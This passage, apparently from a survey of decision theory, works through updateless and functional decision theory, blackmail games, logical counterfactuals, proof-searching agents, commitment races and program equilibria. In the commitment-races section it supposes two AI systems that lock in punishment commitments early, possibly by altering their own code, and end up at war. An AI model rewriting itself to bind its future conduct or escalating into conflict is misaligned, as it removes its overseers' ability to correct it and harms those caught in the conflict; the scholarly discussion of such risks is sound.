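V(targets refuse) = 0.01 × (−1 − 100)/2 = −0.505

From a standpoint this far back, the blackmailer's gains count as much as her losses, so she would commit to paying blackmailers, even though the argument began as a case for refusing.

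Some defenders of updateless theories may accept this, since they think a rational agent should be impartial. Dai's original UDT cannot represent a preference between identical copies, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, and nothing in a history marks one copy as "me". But someone who only wanted a better way to pursue her own interests will want to stop earlier.

Meacham's second formula can avoid this problem because it uses present utilities. If the copy with the button now cares only about what happens to herself, she can evaluate every policy by that measure, and she won't press. The blackmailer's target can likewise ignore the blackmailer's gains and refuse. But the rule then no longer matches what the copy would have committed to before the copying, which is pressing the button. Anyone writing such a rule has to decide whether to take the utilities, as well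 as the credences, from the earlier self.

### Possibilities she had never thought of

A policy can prescribe acts only for situations the agent had thought of when she chose it. An ideal reasoner's prior would cover every possibility, but real agents sometimes meet ones they hadn't thought of. Macé, Clifton and Kollin proposed *open-minded updatelessness* for such agents in 2023. When an agent thinks of a new possibility, she revises her prior to include it, then picks the policy that looks best on that revised prior. She still doesn't use her observations as evidence when she compares policies.

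Suppose that a target of blackmail has only ever thought of blackmailers who threaten everybody. By her prior, a policy of paying loses 10 and a policy of refusing loses 100, so her policy is to pay. Then it occurs to her that some blackmailers forecast their targets' answers with 99% accuracy and act on the forecast. If she held to her old prior, she would go on paying, because it gives no weight to blackmailers like this. An open-minded agent might now give them a weight of 95% and leave 5% for the others. Then

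V(pay) = 0.95 × (−9.9) + 0.05 × (−10) = −9.905

V(refuse) = 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−100) = −5.95

and she changes her policy to refusing.

The result depends on where she gets the 95%. Suppose the new possibility occurs to her only when a letter arrives, and she already thinks of herself as someone who would refuse. Forecasters threaten refusers 1% of the time, and the other blackmailers threaten everybody. If she used the letter as evidence, she would be about 84% confident that it came from someone who threatens everybody (0.05/(0.05 + 0.0095)). If she put that figure into her revised prior, refusing would lose about 84 on average and paying about 10, so she would pay. To get the right answer, she has to work out what weight she would have given to forecasters before the letter came, even though she had not yet thought of them.

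Being open to new possibilities also lets other people influence her. A target who has thought only of forecasters would refuse to pay, so a blackmailer might send her a vivid account of reckless criminals who threaten everyone. If she now gives such criminals a 15% probability, refusing loses 15.85 on average and paying loses 9.915, so she switches to paying. She could ignore ideas from people who stand to gain from them, but some of those ideas will be true.

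Schmied describes the proposal as trying to free agents from their past selves' uninformed commitments, and doubts that it works. The most basic difficulty is distinguishing between thinking of a new possibility, which leads an open-minded agent to revise her prior, and learning that an old one is false, which does not. When the mugger uses a digit of π, whether she pays can depend on this distinction. If working out the digit counts as a discovery that should change her prior, she stops giving any weight to an even digit and keeps her $100. If it counts as an observation, her prior stays at 50% and she pays.

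## What would a different commitment have changed? Predictions and logical counterfactuals

To use the formula V(π), an agent must know what a predictor would have forecast if her policy had been different. There are three main answers. On the causal answer, a commitment can change only later forecasts. On the evidential answer, she should count every forecast that correlates with her commitment, whatever the reason for the correlation. On the logical answer, she should count the forecasts of anyone who runs or models the procedure by which she chooses, even forecasts made long ago.

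The answers come apart when she thinks of committing too late for the commitment to cause anything. Suppose that binding herself is free.

| Should she bind herself to... | Causal | Evidential | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| take one box, after a predictor has studied how she thinks and filled the boxes? | No | Yes | Yes |
| take one box, after a predictor who looked only at her eye colour has filled them? | No | Yes | No |
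| cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with an identical program that strangers wrote on another planet? | No | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, blue-eyed people nearly always take both boxes, other people nearly always take one, and she doesn't know her own eye colour. Binding herself to one box would suggest that her eyes aren't blue, which is good news, but it wouldn't change their colour. Retro Blackmail, where the researcher already has the agent's code, has the same answers as the first row.

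The third row shows the limits of moving the standpoint back to before the universe began. If the two programs have no common history, no decision by one, however early, would have influenced the other. Someone who thinks the programs should cooperate needs to appeal to a non-causal connection between them.

### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares explain this connection with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work, both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even if their designs differ. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees one display can infer what the other shows, because both depend on the same sum. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function. A predictor with an accurate model of an agent is like the second calculator, since his model reaches the same answer her reasoning will. An imperfect model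 weakens the connection but doesn't remove it.

Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator shows, her note depends on the sum too. But if her calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the colours are merely correlated, and she could have bought a green one without changing the colour of the one in Tokyo. On this view, the link between smoking and cancer, when one gene causes both, is like the matching colours, while the link between a choice and the prediction of it in Newcomb's problem is like the matching sums.

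### FDT's formula

FDT replaces causal dependence in CDT with subjunctive dependence. In the version given in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | do(FDT(P, G) = A)) × U(A and Sᵢ)

Here P is the agent's credences, and G is a graph with an arrow from each thing to whatever depends on it, causally or logically. FDT(P, G) is the output of her decision procedure given P and G. While a CDT agent imagines setting her physical act to A, an FDT agent imagines setting the output of her procedure to A and lets everything that depends on that output change with it.

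The formula refers to the procedure that uses it, but this isn't a vicious circle, because the agent needs a name for the output and doesn't have to know its value in advance. A theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

In Death in Damascus, the graph has arrows from the procedure's output to the traveller's act and to Death's location, and from both of these to the result. Suppose that Death is infallible and the fare is $1. The traveller first sets the output to "stay". Her act becomes staying, and Death is in Damascus with probability 1:

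EU(stay) = 1 × $0 + 0 × $1,000 = $0

Then she sets the output to "flee", which moves both her and Death to Aleppo:

EU(flee) = 1 × (−$1) + 0 × $999 = −$1

So she stays. If Death predicts correctly only with probability q, staying is worth 1000(1 − q) and fleeing is worth 1000(1 − q) − 1, so staying saves her the dollar whatever q is.

Her credence about which city she will choose doesn't appear in either calculation, so she can't keep changing her mind as a CDT agent does. Even if she is certain that she will stay and that Death is in Damascus, she doesn't think Aleppo would be safe, because if her procedure had sent her there, Death would have gone there too.

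This stability depends on the arrow from her procedure to Death's location. Suppose Death instead waits in Damascus for blue-eyed people, who nearly always stay, and in Aleppo for everyone else. If she doesn't know her eye colour, each change of plan is evidence about where he is, but his location doesn't depend on her procedure. The FDT agent then has to calculate as the CDT agent does, and is just as unstable.

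In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the formula, the agent's observations are a further input to the procedure. When a blackmail letter arrives, a CDT agent updates her credences on it. An FDT agent uses it only to identify which output she is choosing, namely the one her procedure gives when it receives the letter. The letter doesn't change how she evaluates that output, so she still refuses.

Schwarz points out that if her procedure had given the answer "refuse", she would probably have received no letter, and so would have had nothing to refuse. Oddly, then, FDT evaluates refusing mostly by looking at situations in which she doesn't refuse. He recommends that FDT's defenders stop describing these situations as what would happen if she refused, and describe them only as what would happen if FDT gave the answer "refuse".

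### Supposing the impossible

A fixed procedure with fixed inputs has only one output. If the traveller's procedure outputs "stay", it could not have output "flee", just as 6288 + 1048 could not have been 7337. To compare her options, she has to consider what would be true if the procedure had given an output that it can't give. This is a *logical counterfactual*. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of such reasoning.

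Proponents of FDT consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably impossible. An FDT agent also needs to make only a few kinds of these judgements, such as how a particular forecast would differ if her decision procedure had given a different answer.

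But mathematicians who suppose something false accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions, and Schwarz argues that this defeats FDT. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

Schwarz has a further worry, that making the supposition would leave the agent with credences that break the ordinary laws of probability. She would presumably still be certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false, so she would be certain of some claims but not of what they entail. He also asks what she may hold fixed. A procedure gives outputs for many problems, and if she imagines a different output for one, others might have to change too. FDT could then recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

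He wonders why the supposition has to be impossible. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses A in this problem, which is an ordinary possibility.

Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* develops this idea by distinguishing two readings of "the agent's decision algorithm". If a lottery's winning number was 36, the sentence "the winning number might have been odd" is true when it means that another number might have won, and false when it means that 36 might have been odd. Likewise, "if my procedure had output 'flee'" can mean "if I had been using a procedure that outputs 'flee'", which is possible.

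Kocurek accepts CDT but argues that the possible reading is enough to give FDT's usual verdicts in Newcomb's problem, the smoking case and Death in Damascus. Most people don't know exactly which procedure they use, so they have no reason to imagine a particular function giving an impossible output. An agent is forced into the impossible reading only if she is certain which function she runs and stays certain while she imagines other outputs. An artificial agent that can read its own source code may meet both conditions.

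Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar proposal. The predictor forecasts the output of the function the agent really uses. For his forecast to match her choice, they argue, she must imagine that everyone who predicts her real function predicts as if it behaved like the alternative function, which brings back the impossible supposition.

This objection isn't convincing when the predictor has examined the agent. If she had used a different procedure, he would have examined that one and based his forecast on it. The objection is stronger for the program on another planet. If this program had been different, the strangers would still have written theirs as they did, so on the possible reading this program should defect. The possible reading can handle predictors who have studied the agent, and most of the cases that make precommitment attractive involve such predictors. Only agents that the other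 party hasn't examined need the impossible reading.

For those who do need it, Kocurek lists several existing theories. Some rank impossible worlds by their similarity to ours, and others extend causal models to facts that couldn't have been otherwise. On the theory Kocurek favours, someone who supposes an impossibility is considering a different interpretation of the words that state it. The theorist can describe that person's credences in ordinary logic even though the person's own terms shift in meaning. The credences therefore still obey the laws of probability, which answers Schwarz's worry about incoherence.

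Kocurek's account doesn't yet tell the traveller what to suppose. Many reinterpretations would make "my procedure outputs 'flee'" true, and Kocurek grants that it depends on context which of them are reasonable. The traveller needs one in which the entry in Death's book changes with her procedure's output but the fare to Aleppo stays the same.

### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein describe an attempt to avoid such judgements by using formal logic. *Proof-based UDT* represents the agent as a program, A, and the whole situation as another program, E, which contains the agent and outputs how well things turn out. The algorithm searches for proofs, from the axioms of arithmetic, of statements of the form

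if A outputs this policy, then E outputs this result

The agent starts with the best result and, for each policy, tries to prove that if it adopts that policy, it gets that result. If it finds no proof, it repeats the search with the next best result. It adopts the policy in the first statement it can prove.

In Death in Damascus, the possible results are $1,000, $999, $0 and −$1. Death runs a copy of A, so he and the agent are always in the same city, and the algorithm finds no proof that either policy leads to $1,000 or $999. When it gets to $0, it can prove "if A outputs 'stay', then E outputs $0", so it stays. If Death's copy of A affects the result, a proof can take account of it, even if the copy is written in another programming language, so nobody has to point it out to the algorithm.

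The weak point is the conditional, which formal logic counts as true whenever its first part is false, whether or not its second part is true. So if the algorithm can prove that A won't output a certain policy, it can also prove that the policy would lead to the best result on the list, or to the worst.

The *five-and-ten problem* shows how this can go wrong. An agent may take a $5 note or a $10 note. Suppose it searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y", then takes the note with the higher payoff in the statement it proves. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". Suppose also that if S has a proof, the search finds it before a proof of any other statement of this form.

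If there is a proof of S, the agent finds it and takes the $5. The first half of S is then true because the agent gets $5, and the second half is true because the agent never takes the $10. So if S has a proof, S is true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof can also prove the statement. The agent therefore finds a proof of S, and takes the $5 because it has correctly proved a conditional about an act it won't perform.

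Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm avoids this trap when it evaluates its own choice, because it looks for proofs of the best result first. Suppose that arithmetic proved "if A takes the $5, A gets $10". If the algorithm came to that proof first, it would take the $5 and get only $5, so arithmetic would have proved something false. If arithmetic proves only truths, there is no such proof, and the algorithm goes on to find the proof that taking the $10 yields $10.

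This protection disappears when the algorithm evaluates some other program. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "Low", in a situation where "High" would give 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. It is easy to prove that this program never outputs "Medium", so "if it outputs 'Medium', the result is 3" counts as true, and the algorithm may name "Medium" as the program's best policy. They wonder whether it makes sense to ask what would have happened if such a program had chosen "High", and compare it to a rock with "Low" written on it. The same problem can arise when someone asks what her past self should have committed to, if she already knows what that self did.

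The algorithm may also have to search forever to establish that no proof exists, so no real computer could run it. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best policy, not write a practical program. A bigger problem is that there may be no proofs to find when results depend on chance, or when other agents are searching for proofs about what this one will do. A version that used probabilities would need the probability of each result given that A outputs a particular policy. If A is certain not to output that policy, the agent is conditioning on something with probability zero, as an EDT agent does when she considers an option she is certain she won't choose.

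### How alike must two procedures be?

FDT's formula sets the output of one procedure on one exact set of inputs, including all the agent's credences. Read strictly, the formula implies that a different output would change only the forecasts of perfect simulators. It would not change the forecast of a human blackmailer, who has only a rough idea of how his victim thinks. *Cheating Death in Damascus* accepts that FDT also needs an account of similarity between different algorithms, and that no full account exists.

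Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the earlier payoffs, if the opponent's choice depends on the agent's procedure in this way,

EU(cooperate) = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

EU(defect) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

and the agent should cooperate. Cooperation is better whenever the rate of matching is above 75%. But suppose the two match 80% of the time only because they grew up in the same town. An FDT agent then treats the opponent's choice as fixed, and defecting is 1 better whatever it is. The frequencies are identical in the two cases, so the agent can't tell from them alone which calculation to make.

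The question of what a different commitment would have changed arises even when the other player has only a vague belief about the agent. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. A human player has heard that UDT agents are powerful predictors, so he writes 9 and expects his opponent to adapt. A proof-based UDT agent simulates him, proves that he writes 9, and writes 1. If UDT agents were known for always writing 5, he might have written 5 too, so in a sense his choice depends on theirs. But he reasons only from a rumour about UDT, and the agent treats his 9 as a fixed fact when it searches for proofs.

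MacAskill argues that there is no objective fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign before a number whenever ours wouldn't, and omits it whenever ours would. The two calculators compute the same function if the foreign sign means "positive", but different functions if it means "negative". He thinks the choice between these interpretations is arbitrary, and that it is equally arbitrary whether we say a predictor runs the agent's algorithm.

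The calculator example is a weak objection to FDT, because the foreign display depends on the sum on either reading. If the sum had been 7337, the display would have shown −7337. Similarly, a predictor's forecast still depends on the agent's procedure if he writes it in code. MacAskill's stronger point is that, on most accounts of computation, one physical process implements many algorithms at once. If part of the American economy matched the agent's procedure under some reading, she would have to imagine the economy changing with her choice, so FDT needs a reason to rule out such readings.

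MacAskill also objects that FDT draws a sharp line between predictors and other physical processes, where he thinks there isn't one. Suppose that a physical trait makes people take one box and also, by a blind mechanism, causes the opaque box to be filled. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that the box is filled by someone who looks for the trait and puts the money in if he finds it. MacAskill expects FDT's defenders to recommend one box here, because a predictor is now involved, and he can't see why that should matter. There are also many cases between these two, in which the person filling the box only partly understands what he is doing.

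*Cheating Death in Damascus* doesn't clarify which predictors' decisions depend on the traveller's algorithm. It claims that if Death is reliable, his decision depends on her algorithm whatever method he uses, even if he looks her up in his book. But it denies that a prediction based on eye colour depends on her algorithm, even though that predictor might be just as reliable.

A defender could say that what matters is whether the forecast would have been different if she had reasoned differently and everything else about her had stayed the same. Then someone who looks only at the trait doesn't count, and FDT recommends both boxes in each of MacAskill's two cases. Dependence can also come in degrees. Suppose that her choosing one box instead of two would raise the probability of a full box by w. One box is better when

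w × $1,000,000 > $1,000

or w is above 0.1%. The advice still changes suddenly at that point, but the two options are equally good there, so the change is no more troubling than any other threshold in decision theory. The reply assumes, though, that w has a definite value, and nobody has explained how to find it.

*When to take one box, when to take two* suggests locating the disagreement with CDT through a similar series of cases, from a lesion that gives people a desire to smoke, to one that affects which decision rule they use, to Newcomb's problem. It argues that even when the lesion affects the rule, FDT should agree with CDT that people may smoke, since nobody in the case cares what others with the same rule do. In the graph, the arrow runs from the lesion to the procedure, so setting the procedure's output doesn't change the lesion. It does change the prediction in Newcomb's problem,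 where an arrow runs from the procedure to the predictor.

Counting too many people as similar also leads to bad outcomes. In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against children, the man might not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to him, a miserable one 60 and not existing 0, and he thinks it 90% likely that his father's choice depended on the same procedure. Remaining childless is then worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 under FDT and having children is worth 60, so he has them. A CDT agent compares 100 with 60 and remains childless.

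Nothing the man does can change the fact that he already exists. A defender of FDT might answer that his father had different beliefs and desires, so the father's procedure had different inputs. But the same answer would also separate the agent's decision from most human predictors' models of her, because those models never have exactly her inputs.

### Drawing the dependence by hand

FDT's formula avoids these questions by taking the graph G as given. Someone draws the graph's arrows for the agent, as a causal theorist does for CDT, so she doesn't derive them from a theory of logical counterfactuals.

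*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* carries out this approach in detail. It gives each variable a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how the first one behaves. The mechanism of the agent's act is her policy. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from her policy to the mechanism of the prediction, and none runs from her act. Writing E[U | ...] for expected utility given what follows the bar, the three theories become

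EDT: E[U | act, observations]

CDT: E[U | do(act), observations]

FDT: E[U | do(policy)]

FDT is updateless, like UDT, and the arrows in its graph can stand for logical dependence. A theory can have one of these features without the other. Under an "updateful" theory, an agent chooses an act based on what it has observed.

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin |
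|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT and FDT differ only in the last column, where a computer has compiled the same source code for the agent and her twin. If we model a change to her policy as a change to her own compiled copy, the twin's copy stays the same and she should defect. If we model it as a change in how the code compiles everywhere, the twin changes too and she should cooperate. Both models give consistent graphs, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either.

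The graphs do show that FDT leaves the $1,000 behind in the transparent version because it ignores observations, not because of its special notion of dependence. They also show a general way to avoid the contradictory policies that arise in that version. If a prediction depends on the agent's policy rather than her act, the arrows never form a loop.

But the method works only if we already know which arrows to draw. An evidential theorist can learn the probabilities she needs by watching what happens to similar agents who make each choice. A causal theorist could in principle run an experiment that assigns choices at random, in a way no predictor could foresee. For FDT, we would have to find out what would happen if every instance of a piece of code behaved differently, and nobody has said what observation or experiment would reveal that. The paper calls this FDT's epistemic problem. Yudkowsky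 and Soares likewise regard working out what depends on what as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

The mechanised-graphs paper suggests updateless EDT as a substitute, because it requires only correlations. It gives the same answers as FDT in all three columns and also recommends not paying in XOR Blackmail. It seems to differ only in cases like the gene for smoking, which some philosophers suspect are not well defined. In the eye-colour predictor, which is another such case, an updateless EDT agent who doesn't know her eye colour takes one box because one-boxers rarely have blue eyes, while an FDT agent takes both.

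Two recent proposals try to do without logical counterfactuals. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* adds a variable for the decision theory that an agent follows, and judges a theory by what would happen if a whole population had to follow it, for example through education. It also proposes a "personal decision theory", in which each agent chooses the act from which she estimates that she in particular would get the most, and shows that this theory is optimal by that measure under certain assumptions. People can be given a different theory, so the measure doesn't require supposing anything impossible. But education changes a predictor's forecasts only if it comes before he examines people, so the measure doesn't settle what an agent should suppose about a forecast that already exists.

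*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also does without interventions. Its agent has a probabilistic model of a universe that includes itself, and predicts the results of an act by conditioning on that act. The agent is uncertain about its own policy and thinks that other agents may work in similar ways, so its own acts are evidence about theirs. It assigns a credence to this similarity and can revise it as it learns, so nobody has to decide whether two systems run the same algorithm. The paper claims that this captures some of FDT's core intuitions, but classifies the theory as a form of EDT that conditions on acts. Such an agent would presumably pay in XOR Blackmail, as other EDT agents do.

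## When the blackmailer can commit too

An agent choosing her best policy against a blackmailer usually takes it as given that he forecasts her answer and threatens her only if he expects her to pay. But he can bind himself too, and for the same reasons. Suppose he commits to threatening her whatever she has done to protect herself. Her commitment to refuse then no longer deters him, and if she learns of his commitment before making her own, she does better to stay free to pay.

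In this version of the 10/100 game, each side chooses before the game starts whether to bind itself. The blackmailer can bind himself to threaten his target, and she can bind herself to refuse. A side that doesn't bind itself does whatever suits it best later, given what the other side has done. The table gives her result first and his second.

| | He stays flexible | He binds himself to threaten |
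|---|---|---|
| She stays flexible | −10, 20 | −10, 20 |
| She binds herself to refuse | 0, 0 | −100, −1 |

A pair of choices is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. This table has two. In the first, only she binds herself. She would lose 10 by staying flexible, and he would lose 1 by binding himself too. In the second, only he binds himself. She would lose 100 instead of 10 if she also bound herself, and he gets 20 whether he binds himself or not. Both staying flexible isn't an equilibrium, because she could save 10 by binding herself. If both bind themselves, each gets the worst result in the table.

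The argument for committing to refuse therefore covers only the half of the table in which the blackmailer is uncommitted. If the probability that he has committed is b, she loses 100b on average by committing and 10 by staying flexible, so she should commit only if b is below 10%. She can't work out b from her own options, because his choice depends on what he expects her to do.

The blackmailer's commitment can help him only by discouraging his target from binding herself. If she stays flexible, he gets 20 without it, and if she has already bound herself, committing loses him 1. She therefore has to learn of his commitment or foresee it before she binds herself. Suppose she will bind herself unless she finds out that he has done so first. If he stays flexible, he gets nothing. If he commits, he gets 20 if she finds out in time and loses 1 if she doesn't, so committing is better on average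 when the chance that she finds out in time is above 1/21, or about 5%.

She needs much better odds if the blackmailer will bind himself unless he first finds out about her commitment. Binding herself then beats paying only if the chance that he finds out in time is above 90%. He can be reckless because he loses so little if she refuses.

### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes contests in which each side tries to bind itself before the other does. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other driver sees her do it. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

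Kokotajlo thinks these races tempt all agents who choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls such agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. Concern for their reputations usually restrains them, but may not when the stakes are high.

Which side is "first" in such a race depends on what each knows about the other when it commits, not on which commits earlier. If a target works out in February that a blackmailer will bind himself in March, and therefore doesn't bind herself, the blackmailer has in effect moved first.

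An agent who follows her ideal precommitment can still be harmed by a blackmailer who follows his. She can refuse a blackmailer who bound himself years ago, because she would have bound herself even earlier if she had had the chance, so he gains nothing by binding himself early. But if he reasons in the same way, he acts as if he had bound himself before she did. He threatens her although he knows that she will refuse, and she loses 100 while he loses 1.

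Adding more conditions to their commitments doesn't help, because she can resolve to refuse even blackmailers who ignore refusals, and he can resolve to threaten even targets who have made that resolution. It also doesn't help to imagine both of them choosing before either existed, since they would face the same four outcomes and the same two equilibria. If both act on the commitments they imagine having made, neither benefits from being early, but it is still unsettled which of them should give way.

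Agents who hurry may also commit to something they haven't thought through. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve, early on, to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the *Nash bargaining solution* would give, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could have hoped for. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully, and they end up at war.

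Two reasonable standards for dividing money can conflict. Suppose a man and a woman will get $100 if they can agree how to divide it, and the man has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives him $33.33 and her $66.67, which is two-thirds of the most that each could use. If each has committed to the standard that gives them more, he demands $50 and she demands $66.67. They get nothing, because their demands add up to $116.67.

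Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who see this coming might not make wiser commitments. They would all gain from thinking longer, but each is tempted to commit before it has finished thinking, because others may already be learning about it. He answers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people by noting that people can't bind themselves for life at will, whereas a program might do so by altering its own code. He recalls that when he first heard of updateless reasoning, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and says he is now glad that he couldn't really commit to anything.

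Kokotajlo isn't certain the problem is serious, and the 10/100 game gives some support to both sides. A target who suspects the blackmailer may already have committed has good reason to wait and find out. The blackmailer has much less reason to wait, because he risks only 1 to gain 20.

### Dividing ten dollars

Predicting well can leave an agent worse off in a race like this. In Slepnev's game, two players each name a dollar amount, and the total may not exceed $10. The human named $9, and the agent that could simulate him settled for $1. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power should harm an agent. They compare the human to a player who moves first, because the agent has to adapt to his choice when he can't predict it in enough detail to adapt himself.

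Any pair of numbers that adds up to ten is a Nash equilibrium, including 9 and 1. The predictor's best reply to a 9 is a 1, but it might earn more by committing to a fixed number. If it always adapts to the human's number, everyone writes 9 and it gets $1. Suppose instead that it always wrote 5, and that a share h of human players would learn of this and write 5 too, while the rest would still write 9. It would then average 5h dollars, which is more than $1 if h is above 20%.

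A less rigid policy does better still. When the predictor foresees a 9, it could write 1 with 55% probability and otherwise write 5, in which case neither player gets anything. Someone who writes 9 would then expect 0.55 × $9 = $4.95, slightly less than the $5 he could have had by writing 5. The predictor would still average $0.55 from players who write 9 whatever happens. This policy beats adapting if h is above about 10%.

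Both policies treat 5 as the number to insist on. An equal split is an obvious choice when the players are in the same position and only money is at stake, but even here an opponent who thought he deserved 6 could use the same kind of policy against her demand for 5. A blackmailer and his target aren't in similar positions, so they have no equal split to settle on.

### Programs that read each other

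Game theorists have built exact models of players who can see each other's commitments. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) credit the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard. Tennenholtz (2004) developed it further in *Program Equilibrium*. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's before it chooses an action. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

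In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tennenholtz has both players submit a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical and defects otherwise. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 2. A player who submits any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. But the agreement is fragile, because a single extra space in one of the programs would make both defect.

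In the 10/100 game, both equilibria of the commitment stage reappear as pairs of programs. If the target submits "refuse every threat", the blackmailer does best with a program that leaves her alone. If the blackmailer submits "threaten everyone", the target does best with a program that pays.

Programs that adapt to each other can do even worse than rigid ones. Suppose her program pays only a blackmailer whose program threatens everyone, and his program threatens every target except one whose program refuses everyone. Her program refuses because his doesn't threaten everyone, and his threatens because hers doesn't refuse everyone. She loses 100 and he loses 1. Either of them would have done better with a rigid program, which for her means always refusing and for him means always threatening. The pressure to be rigid that drives commitment races therefore remains even when each side can read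 the other's program.

If each program runs the other to predict its action, neither ever finishes, because the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) simply assumes that programs always stop, or that a program that doesn't stop counts as choosing some default action, such as defecting.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, gives the programs a way to stop. His program cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation can start another, but each has a chance ε of ending the chain by cooperating. With ε at 5%, the chain ends after 20 steps on average, and every earlier step copies that cooperation, so both programs cooperate. An opponent that always defects gets 0.05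 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1 on average, compared with 2 for cooperating. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and find simulation more robust, because it treats programs that behave identically the same way. But simulation can't sustain everything that Tennenholtz's method can, even with two players. With three players, they describe a "hydra of simulations", in which simulating both of the others starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, or 1.9 if ε is 5%.

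Programs can also look for proofs about each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) examines DupocBot, a program from earlier work by Critch and colleagues. DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof, no longer than some limit k, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

Two copies of DupocBot can cooperate with each other, even though each does so only after proving that the other will. If there is a short enough proof that both copies cooperate, they will both find it and cooperate. By a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, such a proof therefore exists when k is large enough. Löb's theorem also explains the agent's mistake in the five-and-ten problem.

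What a program does when it can't find a proof also matters. CupodBot, the mirror image of DupocBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues settle, for the proof system they use, the previously open question of what happens when the two meet. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns any proof into another proof of the same length and each program into the other, so the two programs must do opposite things. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DupocBot must defect while CupodBot cooperates, which gives DupocBot 3 and CupodBot 0.

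### The commitment folk theorem

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) avoids the regress in another way. It illustrates the problem with two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices could make both advertisements true. In the paper's model, a commitment may depend on the other side's commitment, such as the text of its advertisement, but not on the resulting act. A newspaper following this rule would accept only advertisements that set a definite price in response to every advertisement a competitor could place.

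In another of their examples, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each may hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive towards everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate, and neither spouse would gain by switching to a tough one or going without.

The theorem generalizes this to every game with two players and finitely many strategies. For each such game, there is a set of conditional commitments whose equilibria include every *individually rational* result that the players could reach by coordinating their acts, including by a joint lottery. A result is individually rational if it gives each player at least as much as the other player could limit her to. Nobody has to commit, since each player may instead play the original game without conditions.

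In the 10/100 game, the target can always limit her loss to 10 by paying, and the blackmailer can guarantee a payoff of 0 by leaving her alone. The theorem therefore covers both equilibria of the commitment stage and many other outcomes.

| What happens | Her average | His average |
|---|---|---|
| He never threatens her | 0 | 0 |
| He threatens her half the time, and she pays | −5 | 10 |
| He always threatens her, and she pays | −10 | 20 |
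| He threatens her about 10% of the time, and she refuses 20 times out of 21 | −10 | 0 |

Each side can sustain any of these results by committing to punish the other for departing from the plan. If he departs, she refuses him and he gets at most 0. If she departs, he threatens her and she loses at least 10. Commitments can sustain even the last row, although both players would do better in the second. The theorem gives the range of possible agreements, but the players still have to choose one.

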